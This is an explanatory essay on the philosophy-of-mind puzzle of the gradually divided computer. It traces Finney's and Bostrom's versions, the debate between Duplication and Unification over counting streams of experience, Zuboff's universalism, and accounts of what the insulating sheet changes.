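# When does one stream of experience become two? The puzzle of the gradually divided computer

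## What is the thought experiment, and what does it ask?

The gradually divided computer is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. It begins with one computer, built from thick wires and running a program that we assume, for the sake of argument, is conscious. Someone lays insulation along the middle of every wire and then pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program. If there was one stream of experience at the start and there are two at the end, the second began somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where. Hal Finney (1998) posted an early version to an email list in *Is an exact duplicate "me"?*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) worked it out at length in *Quantity of experience*, and most of the vocabulary comes from his version.

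A stream of experience is what it is like to be a conscious subject over a stretch of time. For example, someone might feel the warmth of their tea, hear a motor running outside and have a half-finished thought, all together, before other experiences replace these. The puzzle is about how many such streams there are. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, offer a test for where one conscious subject stops and another starts. Two experiences are unified when there is something it is like to have them together, and a subject is a largest possible bundle of experiences unified in this way. The test is less helpful when an experience in one machine has an exact duplicate in another, because one can still ask whether those are two experiences or one experience with two physical bases.

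Bostrom starts by asking whether two identical conscious systems have two streams of experience or one. He grants that experience supervenes on the physical, meaning that the facts about experience cannot differ unless the physical facts do, but this doesn't settle how many streams there are. He calls the thesis that there are two numerically distinct but exactly similar streams Duplication, and the thesis that the systems share a single stream Unification. Bruno Marchal (2008), in *Bostrom Paper*, a reply on an email list, found the criteria of identity for brains and experiences a bit unclear, and Bostrom never defines them outright. Bostrom instead explains the question through its consequences, such as whether copying a brain in pain adds to the pain in the world.

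### The four steps

Bostrom's computer is made of copper wire, and he begins with a single wire.

1. Current flows along the wire as the computer runs its program.
2. Bostrom places an imaginary plane along the axis of the wire and assumes that no current crosses it.
3. A thin sheet of insulating material goes in where the imaginary plane was.
4. A cut through the insulator frees the two halves, which then move a long way apart.

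The assumption in step 2 is less strange than it sounds, because current runs lengthwise. If the two halves of the wire are at the same voltage at every point along it, nothing pushes charge from one half to the other. The insulating sheet added in step 3 therefore blocks no current.

Bostrom adds that a similar sequence will duplicate memory registers and logic gates. He does not illustrate this sequence, but it could work as follows. A transistor of twice the usual width behaves much like two ordinary transistors side by side that always switch together, and the plane can run between them. A double-sized memory cell holding a 1 becomes two cells each holding a 1 when it is divided. The planes have to line up so that the upper half of each wire feeds only the upper half of the next gate. Once every component has been divided this way, there are two complete computers, each running the whole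 program, although no one built a second machine or loaded the program again.

Bostrom picks the insulation step as the one that introduces the second stream, because an imaginary plane does nothing and step 4 only moves apart what already works independently. On his account, the sheet removes counterfactual dependence, which one part has on another if it would have behaved differently had the other been different. Before the sheet went in, a blockage in the upper half of the wire would have sent current around through the lower half, but afterwards it would not. Since there was no blockage, inserting the sheet did not change the actual currents.

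### What the idealisations are for

No real machine would divide this neatly, but each of Bostrom's simplifications rules out a technicality that someone could use to avoid the question.

The largest assumption is computationalism, the view that a computer running the right kind of program (a mind program) would be conscious. Bostrom needs only a weak form, on which suitable computers would in fact have experiences, whether or not this is a necessary truth. This assumption allows the puzzle to be set in hardware that one can imagine slicing cleanly. Bostrom says that brains in vats would also serve, though it is much harder to picture a neuron split lengthwise and still working. Computationalism also introduces implementation, the relation between a physical system and a program when the system really runs that program. How many streams there are then depends on how many times the hardware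 implements the mind program.

The two computers must also run in lockstep, passing through the same states at the same times. Bostrom ensures this by making them identical and deterministic and starting them from the same conditions. Without lockstep, the machines at the end would soon have different thoughts. Hardly anyone would doubt that different thoughts in separate machines make two streams, so the case is interesting only while the streams, if there are two, are exactly alike.

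Even if both halves are deterministic, they can diverge if they receive different inputs from outside. Harvey Newstrom (1998) made this point against Finney's version in *Is the original alive?*. Two halves that share a printer cannot both print page one. They must take turns using a shared disk, and they need separate addresses on a network, so each half will find out about the other and adapt. Bostrom's computer avoids this problem because the mind lives in a virtual reality that is part of the same program. When the computer divides, the mind's surroundings divide with it, and no outside input arrives to make the halves differ.

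The remaining stipulations are electrical. Half a wire at the same voltage carries half the current, so if the strength of a signal made any difference to the computation, splitting the wire might change the program. Bostrom therefore says that signal amplitude plays no computational role: a 1 is a 1 however strong it is. At step 4 he also has someone adjust the power supply, so that each of the two computers ends up with the current and voltage of the original. This blocks the complaint that the final machines are two feeble ones that add up to one. (Taken literally it asks a bit much. A half-width wire has twice the resistance, so no power supply could restore both quantities without someone thickening the wire as well. Since amplitude does no computational work, nothing in the argument turns on this.)

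Forrest Bishop (2002), in *When Programs Benefit*, objected that the two halves in Finney's version could never be electrically identical. The rest of the machine and the rest of the universe expose each half to slightly different fields, and at some point the numbers stored in neighbouring registers will differ. Comparing the registers to correct them would reconnect the halves that the insulation was supposed to isolate. In *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant gave a longer list of practical problems, including lost network packets and memory errors that force a second read and upset the timing. Another replied that multiplayer games already keep the same simulation synchronized across separate computers.

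One kind of sameness can hold without the other, and the difference matters, though it would be lazy to conclude that both sides have a point about different things.

Lockstep requires only that the two machines' programs go through the same states together. Digital hardware tolerates small electrical differences without changing those states, so the machines can stay in lockstep for a long run even if their electrons move differently. The assumption that no current crosses the plane fails more easily, because any imbalance between the halves would drive a small current across it, which the sheet would then block. Bishop's objection is therefore a bigger threat to the claim that adding the insulation changes no current than to the claim that the machines stay in lockstep.

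### Where the puzzle came from

Finney, a software developer and cryptographer, was arguing with Newstrom about uploads, which are minds transferred into software, on the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists. Newstrom would not let anyone end his program, even if a copy started up elsewhere. Finney asked him about pausing the program for a moment, moving it between processors, and running it on a machine with two of every component. On 12 July 1998 he described a computer with double-thick wires and double-sized transistors, and asked whether it would bother Newstrom if someone shaved half of the circuitry away. He also asked what would happen if a line down the middle of the thick circuitry could switch between conducting and insulating. Finney suspected that "how many circuits" there are is not well defined.

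The next day Finney gave his own view that two instances in perfect synchrony do not differ from one. He set the case out again on 16 July, in the post closest to Bostrom's sequence. The halves stay synchronised because they are electrically identical. No field pushes electrons sideways, so switching the divider changes no electron's path. He then let the insulation vary smoothly between full conductivity and perfect insulation, and asked whether one person could gradually become two, and whether anyone inside would feel it. Newstrom replied within hours that the divider does make two. He added that if the electrons never cross, the circuit was already divided before Finney divided it.

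In November 1998 Finney took the idea to another list, in a thread on whether quantum mechanics implies immortality. Another member had claimed that killing 50 of 100 copies of you amounts to a 50% chance of killing you. Finney answered with an AI program running in lockstep on 100 computers, with wires joining each point in each circuit to the matching points in all the others. If the wires have variable resistance, lowering it gradually turns 100 separate computers into one computer with a lot of redundancy. He saw no reasonable place for a threshold along the way, and held that there was one consciousness throughout. He may later have changed his view. By April 2005, Finney (2005) wrote in *Many worlds theory of immortality* that copying a mind doubles its measure, a weight that members of the list used to calculate chances of survival. This is in some tension with his claim that extra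 copies in lockstep make no difference, although measure is a weight and not a count of streams.

Alexander Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, arrived at a similar construction while arguing against functionalism, the view that a mind is a system of parts defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. He doubles every chip and wire in an electronic mind, paints one of each pair red and the other blue, and then slices through the blobs of solder that join red to blue, leaving only the connections to the outside world. Pruss saw no non-arbitrary answer to how many slices it takes to make two minds, and he counted this against functionalism.

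Bostrom's paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2006. He thanks Finney for comments both there and in an undated earlier draft, so Finney evidently saw the work. Neither version credits Finney with the thought experiment, and thanks for comments are no evidence of where the idea came from. Stories about gradually dividing a conscious system are older still. Schwitzgebel and Nelson trace gradual brain bisection back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel in 1971. Bostrom remarks that people take split-brain patients as candidates for two minds because the hemispheres seem to have different experiences. The divided computer adds to the older stories by removing any such difference between its parts.

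### Streams and survivors

Finney's July posts are about survival. He told Newstrom that he only wanted to know whether the scenarios frightened him. Bostrom rightly sets that question aside, because the number of streams does not determine the number of persons. One person might have two indistinguishable streams at once, and two persons might literally share a single experience. Someone could therefore hold that shutting down one of the two final computers ends a stream but kills nobody, because the person continues in the other. For the same reason, fear of death is a poor guide to the number of streams. Newstrom and Finney could have agreed about which procedures to fear and still disagreed about how many streams were running.

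### Four claims that cannot all be true

With persons out of the way, the puzzle comes down to four claims, each of which looks reasonable:

1. There is one stream of experience at the start.
2. There are two streams at the end.
3. At every stage the number of streams is a definite whole number.
4. No trivial physical change takes that number from one whole number to another.

The conflict appears when we divide the process into *n* changes, each too small to matter, such as adding a speck of insulation to one wire or slightly thickening the sheet. Let Nₖ be the number of streams after the *k*-th change, with N₀ = 1 at the start. Every Nₖ is a definite whole number, and no single change alters it, so Nₖ = Nₖ₋₁ each time and Nₙ = 1. But the process was supposed to end with two streams. This is a sorites, an argument that moves by steps too small to matter from a clear case of something to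 a clear case of its absence, like the argument that removes grains one by one from a heap.

The fourth claim rules out only a jump from one whole number to another. If it ruled out any change, even from 1 to 1.001, the first two claims alone would contradict it, and allowing fractions would not resolve the contradiction.

Those who deny that there is one stream at the start can say that the thick computer had two all along. Newstrom's remark about a circuit that someone had already divided suggests this view. So does a radical panpsychism on which every collection of matter has its own experience, though it implies far more than two streams. To deny that there are two streams at the end is to accept Unification, as Finney did in 1998. A sceptic about machine consciousness, who thinks there is no stream at any stage, rejects both claims.

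Others deny that there is always a definite whole number of streams. They may say that partway through the division there is no fact about whether there is one stream or two, or that the number is a fraction. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that at least one of these must be possible for conscious subjects in general, but they don't choose between them. Bostrom accepts fractional quantities of experience for some ways of separating the components.

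The last option is to accept that a trivial change can create a stream. One stream would then become two at some particular speck of insulation or some exact thickness. Choosing the insulation step as the point of division does not by itself commit anyone to this. Bostrom can say that adding the complete sheet is not trivial, because it removes the counterfactual dependence between the halves even though it alters no current. But the sheet can be added one speck at a time, and then he too has to say how many streams there are when it is half finished.

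## Why think there are two streams at the end?

Bostrom needs to explain what happens when the insulating sheet is half finished only if there are two streams once it is complete. If Unification is true, the insulation never creates a second stream, so there is no moment of division to find. Bostrom therefore argues for Duplication before he turns to the gradual division. He gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

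Bostrom first considers the worry that the question is only about words. A strict physicalist could say that two lumps of matter are doing the same thing, and that whether we call this one experience or two is up to us. Bostrom replies that our choice of words can't settle what we should do or believe, and that part of what Duplication means may be its consequences for action and belief. If so, someone who defends Unification but accepts all the same consequences may not disagree with him at all.

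### Copying a brain in pain

Suppose someone is deciding whether to make an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. Bostrom's argument is short:

1. There is a strong moral reason not to make the copy, because doing so would add to the pain in the world.
2. On Unification, the copy would share the pain that already exists, so making it would add none.
3. Therefore Unification is false.

Bostrom also gives a version about torture. Suppose a torturer is about to put his victim's brain into a state that another brain elsewhere is already in. If Unification is true, the torturer creates no new pain. Bostrom finds it farfetched that a distant duplicate could make the torture any less wrong.

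Most people would probably agree that nobody should make the copy, but the reason is less clear. An ordinary copy would soon have its own experiences, including unpleasant ones, which is a reason not to make it however many streams there are. To test the first premise, we have to imagine that the copy stays in lockstep with the original while the pain lasts and that someone then shuts the copy down painlessly. Making it still seems wrong, but the case is now so odd that this reaction is weaker evidence.

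Our reactions to pleasure and pain also differ. It is much less obvious that running the same happy hour a million times is a million times as good as running it once. Suppose, too, that a company running 100 identical simulations of our world in lockstep is short of money. It can keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, yet many people inside the simulations would surely want the company to keep the one. They may just be cautious, but such caution usually means that we value the only remaining copy of something more than the hundredth. Someone could believe in 100 streams and still value the extra ones very little. So judgements about value don't track the number of streams closely, and the judgement about pain is only moderate evidence for Duplication.

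Some people argue in the opposite direction. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a view called Ignore-Copies. On this view, the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined, so it cannot matter, and copying a painful experience adds no pain. The divided computer does make the number look ill defined. But a number that is unclear in some cases can be clear in others. While a storm is splitting, there may be no fact about whether it is one storm or two, yet two storms a thousand miles apart are clearly two, and they do more damage than one. The post also argues that Ignore-Copies undermines some of the most appealing explanations of probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome happens in some branch but some outcomes are still more probable than others.

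### What we could change in an infinite universe

Bostrom then raises the stakes by making duplicates unavoidable:

1. Space is infinite and contains infinitely many galaxies and planets.
2. Random local processes have some chance, however small, of producing a human brain in any given state.
3. So every possible human brain state occurs somewhere, whatever we do.
4. On Unification, all the brains in a given state share one experience.
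5. So if Unification is true, every possible human experience exists whatever we do, and nobody can cause or prevent any of them.

Bostrom rejects Unification because we obviously can cause pain. The third line follows from the first two. If each region of space independently has a probability *p* of containing the brain state, the chance that *n* regions all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

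The claim that space is infinite rests on the cosmology of the time. In the standard Big Bang model, a flat or open universe is infinite if space has the simplest topology. Bostrom says the data suggested that the universe was flat or open, but not conclusively. The argument would not work in a finite universe, but it would be very strange if an anaesthetic's power to prevent pain depended on the large-scale shape of space.

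Marchal, in his reply to the paper, called this step "wishful thinking". He would be right if Bostrom were arguing that Unification must be false because its truth would be too bleak for ethics. But the step is better read as an argument from evidence. We have a great deal of everyday evidence that anaesthetics prevent pain, and much less for any theory about how to count experiences, so when the two conflict it is reasonable to give up the theory. Marchal himself thinks ethics survives because experiences occur with different relative frequencies, with some histories rare and others common. That doesn't support Unification, since comparing frequencies requires counting or weighing the instances. Marchal in fact thinks that Duplication follows from computationalism.

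A defender of Unification could borrow the idea of weights. There would be only one experience of each kind, but it would weigh more when more brains have it, and its weight would be what matters morally. This restores the sensible verdicts that copying a brain in pain is bad and that torture is bad. But then the weight does everything Bostrom wanted the number of streams to do, and it's unclear what the two sides still disagree about.

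Even if Duplication is true, a utilitarian who cares only about totals has no reason to prevent one more pain if infinitely many already exist, because the total is infinite either way. But under Duplication, our actions can still cause a particular pain that would not otherwise have existed, and Bostrom's argument needs only that.

Finney defended Unification in 1998 but later gave it up for similar reasons. He found that he could not hold three beliefs together: that the number of copies doesn't matter, that distant copies of himself make little difference to what he should do, and that making people happy is valuable. He trusted the first belief least.

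### Why a temperature reading would stop being evidence

The cosmic background radiation is a faint glow left over from the early universe. We believe its temperature is about 2.7 K because people have measured it. But in an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K through faulty instruments or hallucinations, even if the true temperature is 2.7 K. If it were 3.1 K, some observers would similarly read 2.7 K. Both experiences therefore exist whatever the true temperature is, so why should having one of them be evidence about the temperature?

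Bostrom's answer is that the true reading is far more common. He adds a methodological postulate, roughly that you should reason as if your experience were a random draw from all those that exist. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that there are a million correct readings for every wrong one, and consider just these two temperatures. The evidence from seeing 2.7 K then has a strength of

P(see 2.7 | it is 2.7) ÷ P(see 2.7 | it is 3.1) = (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,001) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,001) = 1,000,000.

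Someone who began with no preference between the two temperatures should end up almost certain of 2.7 K.

If Unification is true, this no longer works. Let *a* be the number of exactly specified experiences of seeing 2.7 K that a human could have, counting details such as the room and the observer's mood, and let *b* be the number for 3.1 K. On Unification, each of them exists exactly once in an infinite universe. The probability of drawing a 2.7 K experience is therefore *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) whether the temperature is 2.7 K or 3.1 K. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observation is no evidence for either temperature. Bostrom assumes that *a* and *b* are equal, but he points out in a footnote that it makes no difference if they aren't. For the observation to be evidence, the frequency of an experience has to depend on whether it is accurate.

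A defender of Unification could say you should reason as if you were drawn at random from brains instead of experiences, since brains that read 2.7 K are a million times more common if that is the real temperature. This restores the right answer, but it fits badly with Unification. If a single experience is present in all the matching brains, no further fact makes one of them yours, so it is hard to see why you should reason as if you were drawn from among them. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find another account of evidence, but thinks it would be less natural than his.

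This is the best of his arguments, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's moral reactions to peculiar cases. Our reasons for thinking that the universe is infinite are observations. Someone who accepts an infinite universe because of those observations, and then accepts Unification, can no longer use them as evidence.

### Does your experience depend on distant brains?

Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to direct intuition. If Unification is true, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it has entered a state that no other brain anywhere in space or time has been in. It might stop at 10:34, when it returns to states that some other brain has shared. It seems absurd that your brain's ability to produce experience should depend on galaxies that have no causal contact with us, or on brains that existed millions of years ago.

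This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because it describes Unification unfairly. Saying that your experience starts and stops suggests that you would feel nothing before 10:32. A defender of Unification can say that every matching brain has the shared experience, so you feel things as usual all evening. All that changes at 10:32 is whether the experience would still have existed without your brain. It is still odd that whether pricking your finger creates a new pain depends on what happens elsewhere, but this repeats the copying argument.

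Some theories of consciousness support Duplication without appealing to intuitions about copying. On integrated information theory, for example, an experience belongs to a particular physical structure of causes and effects. Two separated computers contain two such structures, so if either has an experience, each has its own. Computationalism supports Duplication less directly, because an experience might belong to the program or to a particular run of it.

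### Swapping two brains a quarter at a time

Bostrom found only one philosopher who had taken an explicit position, Arnold Zuboff, who defended Unification. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff describes a thought experiment he came up with in 1961, after a school friend told him about a Soviet attempt to swap the brains of dogs.

A mad scientist puts your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. He stimulates both in the same way, so that with each brain it seems to someone that they are reading this page. Then he swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the brain activity isn't disturbed. Zuboff thinks it is natural to say that you stay at your end of the table. If that is right, you also stay there when the scientist swaps another quarter, and you are still there when he has swapped all four.

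But by then all the matter that was on the left is on the right. The scientist could have reached the same result by swapping the two whole brains, and then we would have said that you moved to the other end of the table. The two outcomes differ only in how they came about, and Zuboff thought it implausible that this could decide where you are. He concluded that there had been one experience and one subject all along, equally present in both brains.

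Bostrom answers that the story gives no reason to doubt Duplication. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience. Whether we say that the two brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged all their matter, there are two experiences.

Bostrom is right about this, as we can see by imagining the same exchange with a pair of ashtrays, which Zuboff uses to illustrate the ordinary view. If someone swaps them a quarter at a time, we may lose track of which ashtray is which, but nobody would infer that there had only ever been one. Zuboff can reply that half of an original brain or ashtray can be here and half over there, but he thinks we could never say this of a subject or its experience. His argument therefore assumes that a subject's location after the exchange must be all-or-nothing. Someone who thinks that identity over time can be unsettled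 will reject this assumption. Even someone who accepts it could conclude that history matters after all, which seems a smaller concession than saying that one subject is in two places.

Zuboff's comparison with books is more helpful, because it shows how Unification could be true. Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contain the same novel, and Huck is one character however many copies there are. Cutting both copies down the spine and swapping their first halves changes the copies but not the novel. Zuboff suggests that an experience is like the novel, a pattern that can occur many times and still be one thing.

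That makes Unification coherent, but it doesn't show that a stream is more like a novel than like a performance. When two orchestras play the same symphony at the same time, there is one symphony but two performances. If one orchestra stops, its performance ends even if the other plays on, whereas a novel survives the burning of one copy. A stream of experience happens over time, as a performance does.

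### Switching off fifty of a hundred computers

Jacques Mallah claimed that if 50 of your 100 copies are killed, you have a 50% chance of dying. Finney held that if the copies are identical, you are certainly still alive. Mallah's claim prompted Finney's case of the 100 computers, in which he asked whether his AI would feel anything if someone shut down 50 of them. He thought it would not, whether or not wires joined the machines.

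He is right that the AI would feel nothing, but this is no evidence for Unification, because nobody would feel the loss on either view. If there are 100 streams, 50 continue exactly as before and the other 50 end, with no one left in them to notice. Finney's remark that an AI on double-width circuits would feel no different from one on thin circuits has the same weakness, since how an experience feels doesn't show how many times it is felt.

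Mallah (1999) held in *zombie wives* that doubling the number of implementations doubles the measure of consciousness, just as two people have twice as much consciousness as one. This fits with Duplication. But his 50% also requires an assumption about survival, namely that you are exactly one of the copies and don't know which. Someone who believes in 100 streams and thinks that a person survives in any exact copy could expect to survive when the engineers switch off 50 machines.

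Finney's better argument relies on variable resistances and the lack of a threshold. But someone could start with 100 separate computers, count 100 streams, and use the same lack of a threshold to conclude that the wired machine also has 100. To reach Unification, Finney has to be more confident that a thick computer has one stream than that 100 separate computers have 100. Bostrom's arguments are reasons to be more confident of the second claim, and Finney may have come to find them persuasive. *Copies Count* (Finney 2005), a post about someone who is teleported to Washington and Moscow at once, treats running ten parallel copies as giving the Moscow version ten times the measure.

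### When the two computers begin to differ

Even if all these arguments for Duplication failed, accepting Unification would not solve the puzzle. Suppose that, after the division, an engineer makes the tea in one of the two virtual worlds very slightly warmer. He keeps making small changes until the mind in one machine is drinking tea at home and the mind in the other is being chased across a field. Almost everyone would then say that there are two streams, and we would still have to explain when the second one started.

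The simplest answer is that any difference is enough. On this view, altering one bit creates a new stream with as much in it as the old one, and changing the bit back destroys the new stream. An engineer with 100 computers in lockstep could turn one stream into 100 by altering a different bit in each. A defender could count only differences the minds can feel, which would exclude a bit in unused memory. But if the engineer raised the temperature of the tea by tiny amounts, the smallest rise that one of the minds could feel would still add an entire stream, including sounds and thoughts unrelated to tea.

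Perhaps the second stream grows by fractions as the differences build up, so that there are 1.1 streams and later 1.5. (Bostrom will defend fractions for a different reason, when the insulation thickens everywhere at once.) But each computer is a slightly altered version of the other, so which of them contributes the extra tenth? One reply is that only the altered parts exist twice. The machines would share one sound of a motor outside, but there would be two warmths of tea, one milder than the other. The sound would then be felt together with each warmth, but nobody would feel the two warmths together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's test counts a subject as a largest possible bundle of experiences had together, so by that test a single change would already produce two complete subjects who share a sound, rather than one subject and a fraction of another.

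The last possibility is that a second stream appears when the number of small differences reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 altered bits, then altering the thousandth produces a second stream, although that bit is no bigger or more important than the 999 before it.

Altered bits raise the same difficulties that specks of insulation did. Unification avoids the puzzle while the insulation is being laid, but the puzzle returns as soon as the two machines diverge.

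The process can also run in reverse. Imagine three suffering patients whose brain states are very similar but not identical. If a doctor could nudge the three brains into exactly the same state, Unification implies that there would be one experience of suffering instead of three. Making a patient worse could then reduce the total suffering. Suppose the patients' pains are 10, 10 and 4, for a total of 24, and the doctor raises the mildest pain to 10 and makes all three brain states match. The total falls to 10 on Unification and rises to 30 on Duplication. It is very hard to believe that the doctor has reduced the suffering, since none of the patients feels any relief and one feels much worse. A defender of Unification can refuse to add pains up in this way, or can bring back weights for the number of brains, but as before, using weights means accepting most of what Duplication implies about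 ethics.

### Can there be only one subject all along?

Zuboff avoids the problem at the point of divergence by going much further than Unification requires. He imagines that one of the matching brains now registers a jab in the back and the other a familiar voice, and he says that you experience both next, though not together. He argues that an experience is yours because of its immediacy, the way it is present to whoever is having it. All experience has this quality, so all of it is yours, and every conscious being is the same subject. On this view, no second subject appears when the brains diverge.

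He has continued to defend this view, most recently in his 2025 book *Finding Myself*. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* sets out the probability argument he considers decisive. On the usual view, you would not exist unless one particular sperm cell out of about 200 million had reached the egg, and the same goes for each of your ancestors. For just three conceptions, the odds are 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. If you would have been whoever was born, no luck was needed. Zuboff compares this to waking up in a hotel full of drugged sleepers. You know that the management woke either everyone or one guest at random, and since you are awake, you should bet that it woke everyone.

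The entry raises the objection that only people who exist can wonder why they do, so their existence shouldn't surprise them. Zuboff replies that the guest in the hotel could say the same, and that his inference is still a good one. Zuboff is right about the guest, but all the guests were in their rooms before the management chose, and each could have stayed asleep. Before conception, there was no similar group of subjects who might or might not be born, unless we assume there was already a fact about which possible person would be you.

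In any case, Duplication is about how many streams there are, but the argument is about who has the experiences. Zuboff says that the jab and the voice are as separate as if two people had them. Even if a single subject felt both, that subject would not feel them together, so there would still be two streams.

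## Why would the insulation be the step that matters?

If Duplication is true and there was one stream at the start, some step before the end must have added the second. Bostrom rules out the imaginary plane and the final move, and so settles on the insulating sheet. He also argues for the sheet directly, based on what the two halves of the computer could do separately.

### Checking the eliminations

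Nobody thinks that imagining a plane creates a stream of experience, so step 2 adds nothing. But the thick wire might have held two signals all along. *Replication Ethics* (2017) raises the general question of whether a computer running an algorithm is one instance of that algorithm or several parallel ones that we could pick out by subdividing each wire. If there are several, the second stream was there from the start and none of the four steps created it. We can't settle this by eliminating steps, because that method assumes there is one stream at step 1.

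Step 4 is more complicated, because it includes both a move and a change to the power supply.

Distance seems irrelevant to computation. In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) describe a computer that runs on water instead of electricity, with a thin sheet that slides in along the flow and divides every pipe and gate. Once the sheet is in, they argue, the halves can't count as one just because they are close together, since we could move them any distance apart without changing what either computes. If the two minds came to differ while the halves were still side by side, there would plainly be two streams of experience a fraction of a millimetre apart.

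Someone who identifies consciousness with a physical field might still think that distance matters. A thin insulator stops a current, but the electromagnetic fields of the two halves overlap until the halves move apart, so step 4 could be the important one. However, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Johnjoe McFadden, who defends such a theory, predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. On his view, Bostrom's computer has no stream of experience at any step, so the question of when it gains a second one doesn't arise.

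Distance could matter even to a computationalist if the sheet is very thin. Two conductors with a thin insulator between them form a capacitor, so a voltage change in one disturbs the other. This makes no difference while the halves match. But if they had different inputs, a strong enough disturbance could flip a bit, and the halves would not be fully independent until someone moved them apart. Bostrom therefore has to assume the sheet is thick enough that no signal on one side could change a bit on the other, in which case moving the halves apart doesn't affect the computation.

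The power supply is easier to deal with, because we can imagine turning up the power at step 1, before the computer is divided. If a stronger current could create a second stream, the undivided computer would gain one even though every gate still processed the same 1s and 0s, which no computationalist should accept. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do discuss theories on which consciousness depends on the energy in a field, and on those theories the power supply would affect how much experience there is. But they allow that slicing such a system may well leave two separate centres of awareness, each with less consciousness than the original, so the number of streams could still change when the sheet goes in.

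### Blocking half a wire

Bostrom argues that the insulation matters because the sheet removes a counterfactual dependence between the halves. He illustrates this with a blockage in the upper part of the wire.

Suppose a wire is 10 cm long and someone cuts away the upper half of it for a length of 1 mm. If there is no insulation, the current coming along the upper half moves down into the lower half, passes under the notch and spreads out again on the other side. The wire has half its normal width for 1% of its length, and halving the width doubles the resistance of that part. If the whole wire had a resistance *R*, it now has roughly

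0.99*R* + 0.01 × 2*R* = 1.01*R*,

plus a little more because the current has to bend. A rise of about 1% makes no difference to a digital signal. Beyond the notch, the upper half carries the signal again, and the next gate receives a 1 across its whole width.

If the sheet is in place, the current in the upper half has no other path, so the upper half of the next gate receives none, while the lower half receives the same signal as before. One computer has probably gone wrong, and the other keeps working.

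Current can flow around a notch in the undivided wire, which is some reason to treat the wire as one component with spare capacity. But that can't be the whole reason, because two separate machines can also back each other up. A hospital may have two generators, either of which would take over if the other failed, and they are still two generators. Bostrom argues more persuasively that, before step 3, the halves can't perform different computations independently.

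### Two gates with different inputs

A circuit of two gates shows what he means. The first is an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its output goes to a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Both gates and all the wires are double width. An engineer tries to give the upper half of the circuit the inputs 1 and 1, and the lower half 1 and 0.

With the sheet in place, this is easy. The upper AND gate outputs 1, which the upper NOT gate turns into 0. The lower AND gate outputs 0, which the lower NOT gate turns into 1.

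Without the insulating sheet, the engineer can't set up the inputs. He wants the upper half of the second input wire at a high voltage and the lower half at a low one, but they are one piece of copper. Current flows across the imaginary plane until the voltages even out, and whichever source is stronger sets the voltage of both halves.

| Circuit | Upper half: AND, then NOT | Lower half: AND, then NOT |
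|---|---|---|
| With the sheet | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| Without the sheet, high voltage wins | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Without the sheet, low voltage wins | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |

Each half has four possible pairs of inputs. The insulated circuit can therefore take 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, but the undivided circuit can take only the four in which the halves match. The sheet's only effect on the computation is to make the other twelve possible. Bostrom's two computers never use those twelve, because they stay in lockstep.

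The water computer gives the same result. In its AND gate, two jets of water collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single jet flies past the cup and drains away. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine green water entering through one input in front of the sheet, and blue water entering through both inputs behind it. The front half outputs 0 and the back half outputs 1. Bostrom's wire is still the cleaner example, because slicing the water computer also changes how the water moves. In a real pipe, water constantly swirls from front to back until the sheet stops it.

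In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah (2007) considers a general rule of this sort for counting how many times a machine runs a program. Two runs are independent only if each could have started in any of its states, whatever state the other started in. The amount of experience depends on the largest number of independent runs we can find. By this rule, the undivided two-gate circuit contains one run and the insulated circuit contains two.

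Mallah needs a rule because one machine can be described in too many ways. He imagines a machine whose switches can be set to any whole number from −*n* to *n*. Every switch has the same magnitude, and only the sign matters. We could read the switches by choosing a list of magnitudes to recognise, such as 1, 3 and 6, and ignoring any setting whose magnitude isn't on the list. If *n* is 10, 2⁹ = 512 lists include the switches' actual magnitude, and each gives a legitimate way of reading the machine as running the program. Mallah thinks the program is obviously running once, not 512 times. Otherwise, a being with large switches in its brain could demand as many votes as a whole population. His rule avoids counting the program 512 times because the 512 readings could never start in different states.

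The rule also answers the doubt in *Replication Ethics*. The top half of a thick wire could not have carried a different signal from the bottom half, even though we can describe it as carrying its own. Anyone who rejects the rule would need another way to stop the number of streams from growing with every new way of describing the wire.

Integrated information theory, like computationalism, gives a reason to choose step 3. On this theory, connections count even when they are inactive, so removing one can make a difference even if nothing was passing through it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect slicing to produce two entities on this theory, each with as much consciousness as the original. This support for step 3 is limited, because the theory also implies that conventional computers have very little consciousness to divide.

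### Dispositions to conduct and to block

Bostrom says only that "something like" counterfactuals seems to be involved in telling minds apart, and he adds that a different account of implementation also leads to step 3. That account, from a working paper by the philosopher Colin Klein, relies on dispositions, which are properties that determine how a component would respond to an input. For example, a wire has a disposition to conduct even when no current is flowing.

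Bostrom says that before the sheet goes in, the upper and lower halves of the wire do not have separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal. Afterwards, each half of the computer has a complete set of parts, each with its own disposition to conduct, store or gate signals.

It is less clear that Klein's account supports this. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, holds that computation depends entirely on changes in the computing material's intrinsic properties, which are those it has regardless of its surroundings. But the copper in the upper half of the wire has the same conductivity before and after step 3, and its voltage rises and falls in the same pattern. If only intrinsic properties matter, it is hard to see why the upper half wasn't already running the program.

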